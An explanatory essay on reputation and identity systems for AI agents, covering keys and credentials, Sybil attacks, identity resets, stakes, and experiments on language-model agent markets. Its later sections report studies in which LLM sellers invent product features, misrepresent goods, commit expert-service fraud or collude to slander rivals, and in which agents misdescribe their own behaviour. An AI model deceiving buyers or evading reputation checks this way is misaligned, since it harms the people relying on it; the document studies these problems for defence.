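# Reputation systems for AI agents and the identities they depend on

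## What a reputation system for AI agents needs from identity

A reputation system collects reports of how a party has behaved and shows them to others deciding whether to deal with it. Seller ratings on online marketplaces are the best-known kind, and lenders use credit files in a similar way. Developers are now building such systems for AI agents. An agent here is an AI program that acts for someone over a network, for example by buying or selling services. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and that others can hold responsible for it.

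Every reputation system needs an identifier, the name or key under which it collects an agent's ratings. A shopkeeper who cheats customers can rename the shop, but a face, a lease and a bank account are slow to replace. AI agents have nothing comparable, so an operator can copy an agent, rename it or start a new one in seconds, and the old record then no longer describes a particular agent.

### A purchase between strangers

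Suppose a coffee importer gives its buying agent twenty dollars to find out how long ships are waiting to load at the port of Santos. Three unfamiliar agents sell that data at about five cents a query. One has 400 ratings, nearly all excellent. Another has 12, mostly good. The third is new, meaning its identifier has no record yet. The buying agent cannot inspect the figures before paying, and if the seller made them up, the importer may book the wrong sailing and lose far more than five cents.

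Agents already make purchases roughly like this. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a marketing agency told an agent to prepare a campaign for a protein bar. The agent made nine payments, within a budget the agency had approved, to buy social media research from one provider and eight images from another. Both providers were partners in the pilot. The importer's agent has no list of partners to choose from. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) addresses this situation, in which agents in open markets select and pay providers and no human reviews each one.

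The buyer's agent starts by finding the sellers. Under A2A (Agent2Agent), an open standard for communication between agents, each seller publishes an agent card, a structured description of what its agent can do and how to reach it. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations backed A2A by August 2026. A companion standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects an agent to tools and data, so a seller might use it to query the database behind its service. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, though such counts include repeat downloads by automated systems.

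The buyer's agent next checks whether the agent named on each card really published it, and who is responsible for that agent. Version 1.0 of A2A, from March 2026, lets sellers sign their cards for this purpose. The buyer's agent then reads the record filed under each seller's identifier and picks a seller.

The agent can pay using x402, a protocol that makes payment part of an ordinary web request. Hodge (2026) describes the process in *Who's Actually Paying?*. The buyer requests the data, and the seller's server returns a price with the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". The buyer then repeats the request with a signed authorisation. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the authorisation and settles the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company that incubated x402, has since handed it to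 a foundation that had 40 members at its launch in July 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026).

After delivery, the buyer's agent files a feedback record, which is one stored rating of the seller. The record may go in a public registry of the kind defined by ERC-8004, a proposed standard for listing and rating agents on blockchains. The next agent that doesn't know the seller reads that record. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for networks of personal agents that uses much the same loop, with a round of negotiation between the reputation check and the work.

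The headline numbers are an uncertain measure of this trade, because a scheduled script leaves the same trace on the ledger as an agent does. Hodge, writing for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, counted 198.9 million x402 settlements since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million, or some 26 cents each on average. Most payments are smaller than that. The analysis firm Chainalysis found that over 87% of the transactions it examined were worth between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents, according to iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026). To estimate the agents' share, Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which together made up about half the value. He estimated that agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the rest, or between $150,000 and $1.9 million over sixteen months. The test may miss agents that pay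 a single service repeatedly, as Hodge concedes, but the importer's agent is an early customer even if the true figure is higher.

It also has few other protections, since nobody sues over five cents. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* adds that the rules for card disputes assume human speed and one clear order to point to, and that there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong in a chain of agents paying other agents. The record therefore has to provide protection that courts and chargebacks provide in ordinary shopping.

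The record is useful for this only if every step uses the same identifier. If the seller's card, its ratings and its payment address have no verifiable link to one another, the buyer's agent may read one party's record and pay another. These links are often missing. Agent registries let people declare that they own a payment address, but Hodge notes that the declaration is voluntary and unverified, and that most participants do not make one.

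### Keys, signatures and issuers

These pieces are linked by a key pair, which is two long numbers that a computer generates together. The owner shares the public key freely but keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a digital signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message, and the check fails if even one character changes. No practical computation can recover the private key from the public key.

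A valid signature therefore shows that someone who holds the private key signed the message, but not who they are, how many others hold a copy of the key, or how many other keys the signer has. An ordinary laptop can generate thousands of key pairs a second.

A certificate fills part of the gap. It is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name or other facts. The issuer checks those facts and signs the certificate. The relying party, which is the buyer's agent in the example, reads the certificate and decides how far to trust its subject. Web browsers have worked this way for decades. A browser accepts a bank's website because an issuer on the browser's built-in list has vouched for the site's key.

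Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, carries the idea over to agents with a credential called an agent passport. The sample in the text belongs to an agent named "procurement-bot". It lists the agent's public key, the issuer, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, a trust level, the kinds of action it may take, and dates of issue and expiry three months apart, with the issuer's signature underneath. A relying party that receives a message from the agent goes through these steps:

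1. It checks the issuer's signature on the passport, using the issuer's public key, which it already holds.
2. It takes the agent's public key out of the passport.
3. It uses that key to check the agent's signature on the message.

None of this requires a call to the issuer, although a careful relying party will also check whether the issuer has since revoked the passport. The passport's value still depends on who issued it, because an agent can sign its own. The signature on a self-signed passport will be valid, but the buyer's agent will learn nothing from it beyond what is on the card. Sharif puts such passports at the bottom of the scale unless a relying party has chosen to accept them.

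The framework is one person's proposal, not a standard. It was published as an Internet-Draft in April 2026, with an expiry date of 6 October. It is useful here for its vocabulary and its survey of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools and data to agents. Although signed credentials for agents exist, Sharif found that 99.4% of the more than 1,900 servers surveyed had no cryptographic identity checks, no signed messages and no defence against an attacker who records a message and sends it again.

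An attestation is signed evidence about a device, a program or an agent that a relying party can check. A passport is one kind of attestation, about a key. A chip maker can attest that a key sits inside one of its chips, and an auditor can attest that an agent runs a particular version of its code. The check establishes who signed the statement and that nobody has altered it, but whether the statement is true still depends on the signer's honesty and care.

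### Five questions inside the word "trust"

Whether the buyer's agent can trust a seller depends on several questions, which require different tools to answer. The table applies these questions to the seller with 400 ratings.

| Question | What can answer it | A good answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | A signature that fits the key in a credential | One key controls the card, the payment address and the rated identifier |
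| Who answers for it? | An issuer that has checked the operator | A registered company in Rotterdam runs it |
| What may it do? | A signed grant of authority from the operator | It may sell port data and accept payment |
| What has it done? | Logs and feedback records under its identifier | It has answered thousands of queries, and 400 buyers have rated it |
| Will it behave well next time? | Nothing settles this; the record informs a guess | Probably, if the ratings are genuine and the same program still runs |

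Identity is enough for the top two rows if the issuer has done its job. Permission needs both identity and a separate grant. History and prediction need a record, and identity only assures us that the record belongs to the agent in question.

Common login standards do not meet even the requirement in the table's top row. OAuth lets a user authorize one application to act on an account held with another. It identifies the application, or as Sharif puts it, "OAuth authenticates the container". An agent running inside that application makes its own choices, and the logs do not distinguish it from other agents there.

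A reputation system needs to identify both the agent that acted and whoever answers for it. For a human trader, these are usually the same person. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) separate the two for legal purposes in *How to Count AIs*. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human who can be held to account, while "thick" identity picks out the agents themselves as distinct units that last over time and have coherent goals. They argue that the law will need both, because operators cannot watch everything their agents do, and a penalty deters an agent only if it lands on the right one. Similarly, the importer can complain to the company in Rotterdam without knowing which of its agents supplied the bad figures, but a rating of "the agent" has to attach to a particular one.

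Identifying who is responsible for an agent also does not settle what that party owes when something goes wrong. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and gaps, found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. When an agent buys the wrong thing, Visa says the blame could fall on the person who gave it the task, the platform that ran it, the company that built the model, or the merchant.

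The record contains a log and feedback records, and the log is the stronger evidence. An agent can store a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) of each request and response, and include in every entry the fingerprint of the previous entry. Altering an old entry then breaks the chain from that point on, and anyone who saved the latest fingerprint before the change can detect it. Such a log can show that the seller returned a particular file at a particular point in the sequence, but not that the waiting times in the file were right. For that, the system relies on feedback records, which are opinions and only as reliable as the reviewers who gave them.

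The relying party must still judge how an agent with a given record will behave next. A seller may deliver honest five-cent answers for a year so that it can cheat on one large order. Two buyers can reasonably make different decisions from the same record, since the importer's agent is risking a few cents on the purchase itself and a commodities trader might be risking a cargo.

### Three requirements

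A record can inform that judgement only if the identifier it is attached to persists, is hard to multiply, and is hard to steal or sell.

Persistence matters because an operator can abandon an identifier with a bad record and return under a new one, which is called an identity reset. The third seller in the example has no ratings, and its empty record would look the same whether it was an honest newcomer or a fraudster using a new identifier. Zhang, Ma and colleagues point out that the classical methods for scoring peers in file-sharing networks assume relatively stable identities, which agents do not have by default. A passport that expires after three months limits the damage from a lost key, but the agent's record has to outlast the passport, so someone must vouch that the new passport belongs to the same agent. An identifier can also stay the same while the model behind it changes, and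 *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists such swaps by operators among the ways to evade a reputation system.

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities that pass as independent. The 400 excellent ratings may come from 400 satisfied buyers or from one operator with 400 keys. The requirement that identities be hard to multiply therefore applies to reviewers at least as much as to sellers. A market that vets its sellers carefully but lets anyone rate them is still easy to attack through fake reviews. Counts of participants are unreliable for the same reason. Zhang, Luo and Kate cite more than 550,000 agent identities registered in blockchain-based markets by October 2026, but any number of these could belong to the same operator. How hard it needs to be to create identities also depends on what an attacker could gain. A one-dollar fee per identity would make it pointless to fake 400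 reviewers for a few five-cent sales, but would hardly deter someone seeking a $10,000 order.

A reputation system can fail even when every rating is honest, because identities can be stolen or sold. Anyone who copies the best-rated seller's private key, or buys it from the operator, inherits the seller's record and can sign messages that pass every check. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists stolen and compromised identifiers among the limits of any scheme of agent IDs. Sharif's draft forbids moving an identity to another agent without the issuer's consent and requires operators to protect private keys from extraction. It recommends special hardware where the stakes are high and allows ordinary memory where they are low. The rule against transfer does little on its own, because signatures made with a copied key are identical to those made with the original.

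The requirements also conflict. An honest operator who discovers that a key was stolen needs to retire it and carry the good record over to a new one, but a dishonest operator may want to retire a key to escape a bad record. The keys alone don't distinguish the two cases. An issuer that knows the operator can tell them apart, unless the operator has gone to another issuer.

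## Why cheap identities weaken reputation

An agent can shed a bad record by taking a new identity, so buyers have reason to distrust every new agent, including the honest ones. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes the harm this distrust causes. It was written with sites such as eBay in mind, where a seller with bad feedback could register again under a new email address.

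### A market where names are free

Their model is a game with many periods. In each period, players meet in random pairs and simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or cheat. The table shows the points each player earns.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player cheats** | 2 | 0 |

A player earns one extra point by cheating, whatever its partner does. But if both players cheat they earn nothing, while if both cooperate they earn one point each. After each period, a fixed share of the players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier, but before each period a player may swap its identifier for a new one without penalty, and nobody can then tell it from a real newcomer. Players also make occasional mistakes. In an online game, for example, a dropped connection can look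 like a player quitting on purpose.

If players could not change their names, a simple rule would keep almost all of them honest. Each player cooperates with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and cheats anyone who broke it. A player who breaks the rule gains one point now and loses two in the next period, if it is still in the game. The rule is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

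This equilibrium fails when new names are free, because a player can cheat, take a new identifier and be treated as well as any other newcomer. Under a harsher rule, everyone cheats forever once anyone has cheated. A new name doesn't help a cheater avoid this punishment, so the rule works as long as nobody ever cheats, but a single mistake or vandal ends cooperation permanently. Limiting the punishment to a few periods does not help in a large population, where someone cheats, even if only by mistake, in nearly every period.

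Friedman and Resnick found a more robust rule, which they call "paying your dues". Two veterans cooperate with each other, and so do two newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer must cooperate, while the veteran cheats some of the time. After one period of this, the newcomer counts as a veteran. A cheat who takes a new identifier therefore has to go through another period as a newcomer.

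The dues only need to be large enough to cancel the one point that cheating brings. If a tenth of the players leave each period and mistakes are rare, the paper's formula implies that veterans have to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. The average player then earns about 0.95 points a period, compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a quarter of the players leave each period, the average falls to about 0.86. The loss grows with turnover because more meetings involve a newcomer, and most newcomers have done nothing wrong.

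Ordinary markets have similar customs. Sellers on eBay waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and new sellers had to accept lower prices. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send their cards first.

### Why no other rule does much better

Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large relative to the rate of mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than paying dues, even one designed to catch cheats and spare real newcomers.

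The proof starts from the premise that someone will find it worthwhile to cheat and return under a new name unless veterans can expect to earn sufficiently more than newcomers. Every stable rule must therefore treat newcomers worse, but some ways of doing so destroy less value than others. When a veteran cheats a cooperating newcomer, the newcomer loses two points and the veteran gains one, so the pair loses one point in total. Rules that waste newcomers' time, such as limiting them to small trades with no benefit to anyone else, destroy more value to create the same gap in earnings.

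Imposing dues on newcomers only after a period in which someone cheated would work in a small group. In a large population, someone almost always slips, so newcomers would face dues in nearly every period. Scaling the dues to the number of cheats also fails, because one player's decision barely changes the total and therefore barely changes how that player can expect to be treated under its next name.

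A real market would probably do worse than the model, because the model makes two other assumptions that favor reputation. The first is that the public history is complete and true, but eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback because they feared getting some in return. The second is that players leave at random and without warning, so nobody can plan a last round of cheating.

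### Two remedies and what they cost

A market can charge newcomers an entry fee instead of making them earn trust. If the fee for each new identifier is high enough, returning under a new name is no longer worthwhile, so everyone can trust newcomers from the start. The fee wastes nothing if the market shares the proceeds among existing participants, but they then have a reason to stay just for the payout, and anyone who expects to leave early will not earn the fee back. If the market keeps the money, some people will not join.

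The harder problem is that the same fee deters the rich less than the poor. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which players stay for ten periods on average and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. A fee would have to be about 111 to stop a rich player from cheating and paying again, but a poor player could expect to earn only about 10 during its stay, so it would never join. Agent markets are likely to have the same problem, since a fee that deters a student with one agent may not deter a well-funded fraudster.

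The other remedy is a free identifier that its owner can never replace. A trusted intermediary gives each person only one for each "arena", such as a marketplace or a group of support forums. Players can still use ordinary identifiers, but everyone else cheats them if they do. Choosing the irreplaceable kind therefore commits a player to keeping their record. This makes full cooperation possible again, apart from mistakes, without pricing anyone out.

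The intermediary does not need to know which identifier belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick use a technique called a blind signature, which resembles signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper:

1. The applicant generates a new key pair and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number.
2. She signs the request with another key, which is tied to her real name.
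3. The intermediary checks that she has never had an identifier for this arena, and signs the disguised key.
4. She removes the random number, which leaves a valid signature on her new public key.

The intermediary learns that she has an identifier but not which one, unless it can guess from the timing. She can guard against that by waiting a while before using the identifier.

This remedy has drawbacks too. The intermediary must either be a monopolist or share its list of applicants with its competitors, and someone has to audit it. People can borrow a friend's name to get an extra identifier. A wide arena makes a bad record harder to escape, but it also links activities that people may want to keep apart. The scheme assumes that every applicant already has a key tied to a real name. For AI agents, the allowance must go to operators, because an agent can copy itself and apply again.

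### Telling strangers apart without an authority

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, named the attack and showed why participants in large systems cannot establish for themselves that strangers are distinct. Many designers would rather rely on such checks than on an intermediary.

Douceur's model favors the defenders by assuming that every message arrives, attackers cannot break the cryptography, and nobody can flood the network. But participants know one another only through messages, and no trusted body vouches for anyone. A participant can therefore accept a stranger either by testing it directly or by relying on participants it has already accepted.

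A direct test has to require something that one party could not do under two names at once. For example, the tester might send a stranger a random number and allow a short time to find other numbers that, combined with it, produce a hash ending in a certain number of zeros. The stranger can find them only by trial and error, so passing the test twice in the same interval takes twice the computing power. But the test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with a thousand times that participant's computing power can pass as a thousand participants.

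The tests also have to happen at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can register any number of identities with one computer by solving the puzzles one after another. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can give each identity a large file to store and later ask for random pieces of it. For this test to work, the file has to fill most of the participant's disk, which leaves little space for useful work.

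Letting accepted participants vouch for strangers makes it easier to get fake identities accepted. If a stranger needs ten accepted participants to vouch for it, attackers who get ten identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many fakes as they like. Even a single weak attacker can get many identities accepted if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 400 honest participants, it can present a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 40 accepted identities.

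A system without an authority is safe only if everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at once, and each identity needs more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest ones. Douceur judged that no large system could meet these conditions. These look no easier to meet for AI agents, because their operators can rent a thousand machines for an hour.

Requiring a puzzle for each identity means that every fake one takes computing work, which may be enough of a deterrent where there is little to gain. But such tests limit identities by resources rather than by person, so an attacker with a thousand computers can still create many. That attacker is in the same position as Friedman and Resnick's rich player, for whom the fee was too small to matter.

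Some systems that appear to have no authority depend on one. Douceur mentions a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the body that allocates addresses. Another system relied on the company that vouched for keys built into devices. A designer who overlooks this dependence may lose the protection that authority provides without noticing. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have removed much of the control over allocation that the storage network depended on.

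Sybil attacks also undermine the dues imposed on newcomers. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players use one identifier at a time and meet at random. An operator that has many identifiers and can choose its trading partners could have its agents trade with one another, so that each builds a good history before it meets a stranger.

### When an agent cashes in its reputation

In Friedman and Resnick's game, every meeting is worth the same amount. In a real market, a good reputation brings more and larger orders, so there is also more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this.

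In the model, an agent's record consists of its score, which is how well buyers have rated it, and its maturity, which is how much evidence supports that score. Together they determine how much business the agent gets. An agent with a perfect score from three buyers gets little business, and so does an agent with a long record of poor work.

In each period the agent either works honestly or cheats. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on its business and chooses how much to spend on quality, which affects its later ratings. If it cheats, it takes a share of the money customers have entrusted to it, loses any stake it has deposited, pays for a new identity and starts again with an almost empty record. It chooses whichever is worth more over its whole future, with later income counting for less.

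As a rough rule, cheating is profitable when the gain exceeds the sum of the income lost while rebuilding a reputation, the cost of a new identity, and the stake forfeited.

Suppose an established agent earns 10 a day after expenses, while a new agent earns 4 a day for its first 30 days and 10 after that. An agent that cheats and starts again under a new identity loses 6 a day for 30 days, or 180. If the new identity costs 5 and there is no stake, cheating is profitable only when it gains the agent more than 185. The agent would lose money by cheating customers who have prepaid a total of 150, but would profit if they had prepaid 300. A stake of 115 would raise the cost of cheating to 300 and remove that profit. Without a stake, the agent could cheat again every month, once its new record had matured.

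The paper's full equation adds to this rule the honest income that the agent gives up on the day it cheats, which is 10 here. It also discounts future income. At 1% a day, the 180 lost while rebuilding is worth about 155 today. With both changes, the break-even gain without a stake is about 170 instead of 185. With a stake, the equation also includes the cost of locking up that money for the day, which the agent avoids by cheating. This makes cheating slightly more attractive.

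Discounting matters much more for an agent that may be shut down soon. If the operator has a one-in-ten chance of shutting it down each day, the loss from rebuilding falls from 180 to about 52. Human sellers who are about to leave a market also seem to behave worse. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left.

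The rule also assumes that an operator that cheats has to start over with no reputation. An operator that already has a second agent with a good record could move its business there and lose much less than 180. Gatta and colleagues leave multiple identities for later work, so their model probably understates the temptation to cheat where Sybil attacks are easy.

The paper shows that a better reputation can make an agent less trustworthy. In its baseline numbers, an honest agent earns a fee of 6% on its business, while a cheat can take 70% of it. If future income loses a tenth of its value with each period of waiting, one dollar of business in every period is worth 60 cents in lifetime fees, less than the 70 cents the agent could take immediately by cheating. Each extra dollar of business that a better reputation attracts therefore increases the reward for cheating more than the reward for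 honesty. If future income loses only 5% per period, the fees are worth $1.20, and a better reputation makes the agent more trustworthy.

With the 10% discount and the paper's other baseline numbers, the formula gives a turning point of about 45% of the maximum business an agent can attract. A smaller agent protects its reputation because it holds too little money to make a new identity worthwhile, while a larger one gains more by cheating and starting again under a new identity. The formula describes a limiting case in which records hardly change, so an agent that cheats never really rebuilds its reputation. The paper's numerical solutions are close to the formula's results when records change slowly, but differ more when records change faster.

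A buyer with a large order cannot choose an agent by rating alone. The buyer also needs to know how much of other customers' money the agent is holding, and what the agent would lose by disappearing with it.

Other things being equal, cheating is also more attractive when the market lets a seller keep more of its record afterward. A seller with 400 five-star ratings that gets a single one-star rating for stealing still averages 4.99, so being forced to start again can hurt it more than the bad review. Gatta and colleagues compared a cheat that keeps its old identifier, with a lower score but a mature record, to one that has to start again.

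### What a stake changes

A stake can deter cheating where reputation alone cannot. In the example with the turning point at 45%, suppose each agent must deposit 10% of the value of its business, and that locking up the money costs 3% of the deposit per period. By the same formula, honesty is then the better choice at every size. An agent that cared only about the current period would need a stake of about 61% to stay honest, so much of the deterrence still comes from the future business that the agent would lose by cheating.

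Honest agents pay for this protection in every period, because they cannot use the deposited money while it is locked up. In the example, this costs them about a twentieth of their fee income. The cost depends on what else they could have done with the money, so Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on deposits or accepting assets that have few other uses.

If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat for an agent with a lot of business, because it reduces the income from staying honest. This never leads an honest agent to cheat if records change slowly and the costs stay within the paper's limits. The paper leaves open what happens when a stake is so large that the cost of holding it uses up the whole fee.

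Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. An agent puts effort into quality to win more business later, and that business is worth less if each order requires a larger stake. In the model, a higher stake never raises the effort of agents that always stay honest and may reduce it. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that still prevents cheating.

Somebody also has to decide when an agent forfeits its stake. Friedman and Resnick considered such deposits but saw an advantage in entry fees, which don't require a central authority to judge who has misbehaved. In *Tempting the Agent*, every act of cheating is penalized automatically. If a market catches only one act in five, a stake of 50 deters cheating only as much as a stake of 10 that is always forfeited. The threat to the agent's reputation shrinks in the same way, because an agent that isn't caught keeps its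 record.

### Do language-model agents respond to reputation?

These models assume that an agent works out which choice benefits it most. Language models may not do this, and several recent experiments have tested how they respond when others can judge them.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built RepuNet and tested it on groups of 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent writes a short opinion of its partner and scores it between −1 and 1. The agent may pass this opinion on as gossip, and it decides whether to deal with that partner again. The agents faced a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game in which one side could break its promise to share the returns. The researchers ran each scenario five times and removed parts of the system to see which mattered.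 The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no stored reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The effect is large, and most of it comes from opinions agents form firsthand. Gossip added little, perhaps because about 90% of it was positive in the scenario where the researchers measured its tone. The comparison does not isolate fear of a bad reputation, because the full system also prompts agents to think about their partners and lets them avoid bad ones, which would raise cooperation even without that fear.

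*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a donation game in which one agent can sacrifice some of its own payoff to give another a larger benefit. No pair meets twice, so recipients cannot repay donors directly, and an agent gains from generosity only if others hear about it. The four reasoning models tested never cooperated when actions stayed private, but they cooperated between 69% and 100% of the time when recipients could post public messages about donors. In games with a known last round, where theory predicts that cooperation will break down, they mostly refused to cooperate even with public messages. These models seem to have followed the incentives closely, while some of the ordinary chat models were generous even when it was not in their interest.

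Zhu and colleagues also added two colluding agents that always cheated, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the public messages with their own experience. But two liars in a fixed group are a much weaker threat than an operator that can create an unlimited number of them.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models running simulated shops wrote product listings in competition with rivals. Even when told to be honest, the models invented product features in 63% to 80% of cases. The study then added a reputation penalty based on customer complaints. The penalty ignores complaints up to roughly the rate that honest sellers receive by mistake, and it becomes harsher as a seller's reputation rises, because buyers are assumed to check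 trusted sellers less carefully.

The models invented much less when lying lost them sales, but only if the system also added a note to a seller's prompt whenever its score fell, asking it to reconsider what might have caused the drop. Explaining the reputation rule in advance did not produce the same self-correction. An incentive that would change the behavior of a rational seller may therefore fail with a language model that does not connect its lost sales with its lies.

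Lei and colleagues compared ratings with deposits in a market where GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the true quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings. With ratings alone, sellers misrepresented their goods. In another version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, and a buyer who successfully challenged the claim received the deposit minus a fixed fee. The deposits reduced deception and kept the market working better when the researchers put sellers under financial pressure.

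Reputation also depends on buyers paying attention to it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) examined expert services, such as repairs, where the customer cannot tell what work was needed. Experts got away with widespread fraud over repeated rounds because the customers, also language models, seemed to look mostly at prices. Letting customers track their own experts' behaviour had only a small positive effect. In terms of *Tempting the Agent*, a seller loses nothing from a bad record that does not reduce its business.

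None of these studies tests what happens when agents can easily change names. RepuNet and the donation game keep each agent under one name, and Yang and colleagues carry each seller's score from one round to the next. The trading rounds Lei and colleagues describe have no step for a seller to take a new identifier. Researchers could add such a step to a simulation like *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment in which agents for consumers and businesses search, negotiate and trade. The donation game gives some reason to expect problems when agents can change names, since its reasoning models cooperated when a good reputation benefited them and stopped when it did not.

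## What an agent's identifier is attached to

In Friedman and Resnick's game, a player can change its name but remains the same player. An AI agent can also keep its name while nearly everything else about it changes. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) models an agent on a blockchain as five separate items: an identifier, the keys it controls, a list of its capabilities, a reference to its AI model, and its degree of autonomy. An operator can replace the model without changing the other four. A buyer who reads 400 good ratings therefore needs to know what the ratings describe.

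### Six candidates

| Candidate | What changes it | What copies it | Does past conduct still predict future conduct after a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Expiry, loss or planned replacement | Anyone who can read the key file | Yes, if the same agent and operator hold the new key |
| Device | Repair, or a move to another server | Nothing, if its security chip works as designed | Yes, if the same program runs on the new device |
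| Model weights | An update, a swap or further training | Copying a file, or renting the same model | Sometimes; it depends on the two models |
| Prompt and memory | Edits, and every new job | Copying text | Partly; models use the same text differently |
| Running instance | Every message it receives | Reloading or branching its saved history | Usually, unless someone hijacks it |
| Operator | New owners, staff or policies | Registering another company | Unclear for the quality of any one agent |

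An identifier attached to a key is the easiest to check, but the key doesn't affect how an agent behaves. A device doesn't either, since the same server can run an honest program today and a dishonest one tomorrow.

The weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training, matter much more. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) found stable traits in logs of agents at work that distinguish one model from another. But many sellers rent the same model, so a record kept by model alone would pool the work of unrelated agents. Those agents differ mostly in their text, which includes a prompt with standing instructions and a memory with notes or logs from earlier jobs.

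*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) proposes identifying each instance, roughly one user's session with an AI system. Two instances of the same system can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker took over one of them. But an instance that answers only one query ends before it can build a track record.

The operator usually outlasts all of these. It chooses the model, writes the prompt and decides when to update, so a buyer should be able to learn something about its next agent from its past choices. How much is uncertain, because the experiments described here compare models, not operators.

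### A thousand good jobs, then a new model

Suppose an agent checks customs papers for coffee shipments and has done 1,000 jobs without an error. If the jobs were alike and the agent did not change, a buyer could be about 95% confident that it fails fewer than 3 times in 1,000. The operator then moves the agent to a cheaper model but keeps the same key, prompt and memory. Its signatures still pass every check and its score is still perfect, but the buyer has no evidence about how well the new model does this work.

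Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave three models the same persona, a rule-abiding office assistant, and the same memory of three occasions when it had refused to cut corners. Each model then faced 96 scenarios from 12 regulated fields. It first stated how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose an option and answered someone who challenged the choice. The researchers repeated each scenario five times in each of four set-ups, for a total of 5,760 runs, and a separate model judged the answers.

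| Model | Followed the rules after the challenge | Change due to persona and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | +1.2 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | −0.2 points |

Rerunning the same model changed its result by less than one point. Swapping Gemma for GLM lowered compliance by 3.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 6.2. The 2.5-point gap between Gemma and DeepSeek is weaker evidence, because its interval starts at 0.1 and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The results for GLM and DeepSeek were too close to tell apart, so an agent's old record might remain nearly as useful after a swap between them.

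The persona and memory helped Gemma but had no clear effect on the other two. Without them, Gemma would have fallen from first place to below GLM. An operator that copies an agent's text files to a new model cannot assume they will have the same effect.

Suppose the customs agent's new model makes 3.3 errors per hundred jobs. After another 100 jobs, the agent's record will be about 1,097 good jobs out of 1,100, or 99.7%. A buyer who sees only this total will hardly notice the change, unlike one who can see that only about 97 of the 100 jobs since the swap were good. The real difference could be smaller, because the test scenarios put unusual pressure on the models, or larger, because the test covered only three models and one kind of behaviour.

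Asking the agent whether it has changed would not help. All three models declared a strong commitment to the rules in every run, including those in which they went on to break the rules. A note telling the agent that its infrastructure, but not its values, had changed also made no significant difference. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models to describe their typical behaviour on 23 points, such as what they do when they cannot meet every constraint. Their answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

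An update to a newer version of the same model can also cause new errors, even if it improves average performance. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for questions that an old version answered correctly and its successor got wrong. In five updates tested on one programming benchmark, the old versions each solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. The models were small and did not use a separate reasoning phase, so the rates may differ for current agents. But a customer who relies on an agent for one kind of job could still be worse off after an update that helps most other customers.

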